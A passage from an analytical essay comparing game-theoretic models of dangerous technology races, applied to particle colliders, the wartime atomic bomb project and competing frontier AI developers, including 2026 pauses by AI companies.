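If a country that races alone wins only three times in four, the limit rises to 0.45. The two countries would find it hard to start a moratorium, because a country that expects the other to race does better by racing too. It faces the same 15 per cent risk either way, and racing gives it a chance of winning. In this example, a moratorium works only if each side believes that the other is observing it.

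A lead can make restraint possible without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can advance their capabilities past the point safety research can handle. In the pattern it calls pacing, the leader advances a chosen distance past that point, then stops until safety research or the other firm catches up. The follower always races. If the firms are level, both pause when only slightly past the safe point but race when far beyond it. Even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, a race remains a stable outcome.

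### One collider, two wartime powers and several AI developers

The two main models make the following predictions for the three cases:

| Case | Armstrong and colleagues | Polborn |
|---|---|---|
| One collider | None, since a race needs at least two teams | No temptation to go beyond the safe level |
| Two wartime powers | Great danger if each hates the other and they seem evenly matched | The worst number of rivals if *π* is 1 or less; extreme recklessness if a decisive weapon makes *π* and *α* large |
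| Several AI developers | Usually more danger with each extra team; the leader's care depends on its lead | More danger than with one developer; less than with two if *π* is 1 or less |

The prediction for a lone collider is too reassuring, because it treats a rival as the only reason to take a risk. Brookhaven and CERN had other reasons, such as the money already spent. Neither model includes losses from delay, or benefits from the technology itself that grow with the risk.

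Adding the partial competition between laboratories changes little. Suppose two laboratories each value a discovery at a millionth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and *α* is still 10. The left side of the condition falls to 0.0000025, and in the simplest example the risk they accept falls to the same level. By Adrian Kent's method of counting, a risk of 2.5 in a million to six billion people amounts to 15,000 expected deaths. The players in the model weigh only their own losses, so they may accept a risk that the public would refuse.

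The wartime case depends on what each side thought of defeat. Polborn points out that someone who truly preferred Nazi rule to any risk of ending the world would have a *π* of 0 and would not race. Arthur Compton stated that principle but kept working on the bomb. Polborn thinks Compton accepted some risk after reflection, although building a bomb did not by itself require him to.

Both models assume a real opponent, but a mistaken belief in one drove the American project. The American case also qualifies the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because that finding is an average over every possible gap between the teams. A leader that learns it is far ahead can be careful, and the Americans would have learned this in 1942 from accurate news about Germany. By July 1945 they did know, but they were under pressure from the Potsdam conference, which neither model includes.

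Polborn's model also fits the physics badly. It assumes that beyond some point, more powerful technology brings a greater chance of catastrophe, but no bomb the project could build came anywhere near the point of igniting the atmosphere. Polborn is right that the remaining worry was whether the physicists had chosen the wrong model, and he cites a later hydrogen bomb test that produced 2.5 times the predicted yield because its designers had overlooked what one form of lithium would do. Fallout was the more realistic danger at Trinity, but it fell on ranchers and townspeople who were not players in the race. A model in which decision-makers share the harm will underestimate how readily they expose other people to it.

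Of the three cases, AI fits the models best, because it has several real competitors and public test scores that show roughly how far apart they are. In the 2013 model, a race is dangerous when rivals are close and know it, because the leader has little room for precautions. The models differ on what would happen if five equally matched developers merged into two. The 2013 model usually predicts less danger, while Polborn's predicts more as long as *π* is small. In both models, merging all five into one would eliminate the race.

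Putting realistic numbers into any of these models is much harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a case with three companies and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Strict outside assessment and a government limit on risk together cut that chance to 40 per cent. The same measures would cut a starting chance of 25 per cent to 10 per cent. The main figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and illustrate a scenario rather than estimate the actual danger.

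The pauses of 2026 contradict one of Polborn's main results, that no rival will stay more careful than another. The pacing pattern fits Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, which used up part of a lead, better than it fits OpenAI's September pause, which followed an incident. In the 2013 model and Polborn's, competitors know from the start how their precautions affect risk, and they choose those precautions only once. AI developers release one AI model after another and learn from what goes wrong, so an accident can change their view of the danger even if their rivals' behavior has not changed.
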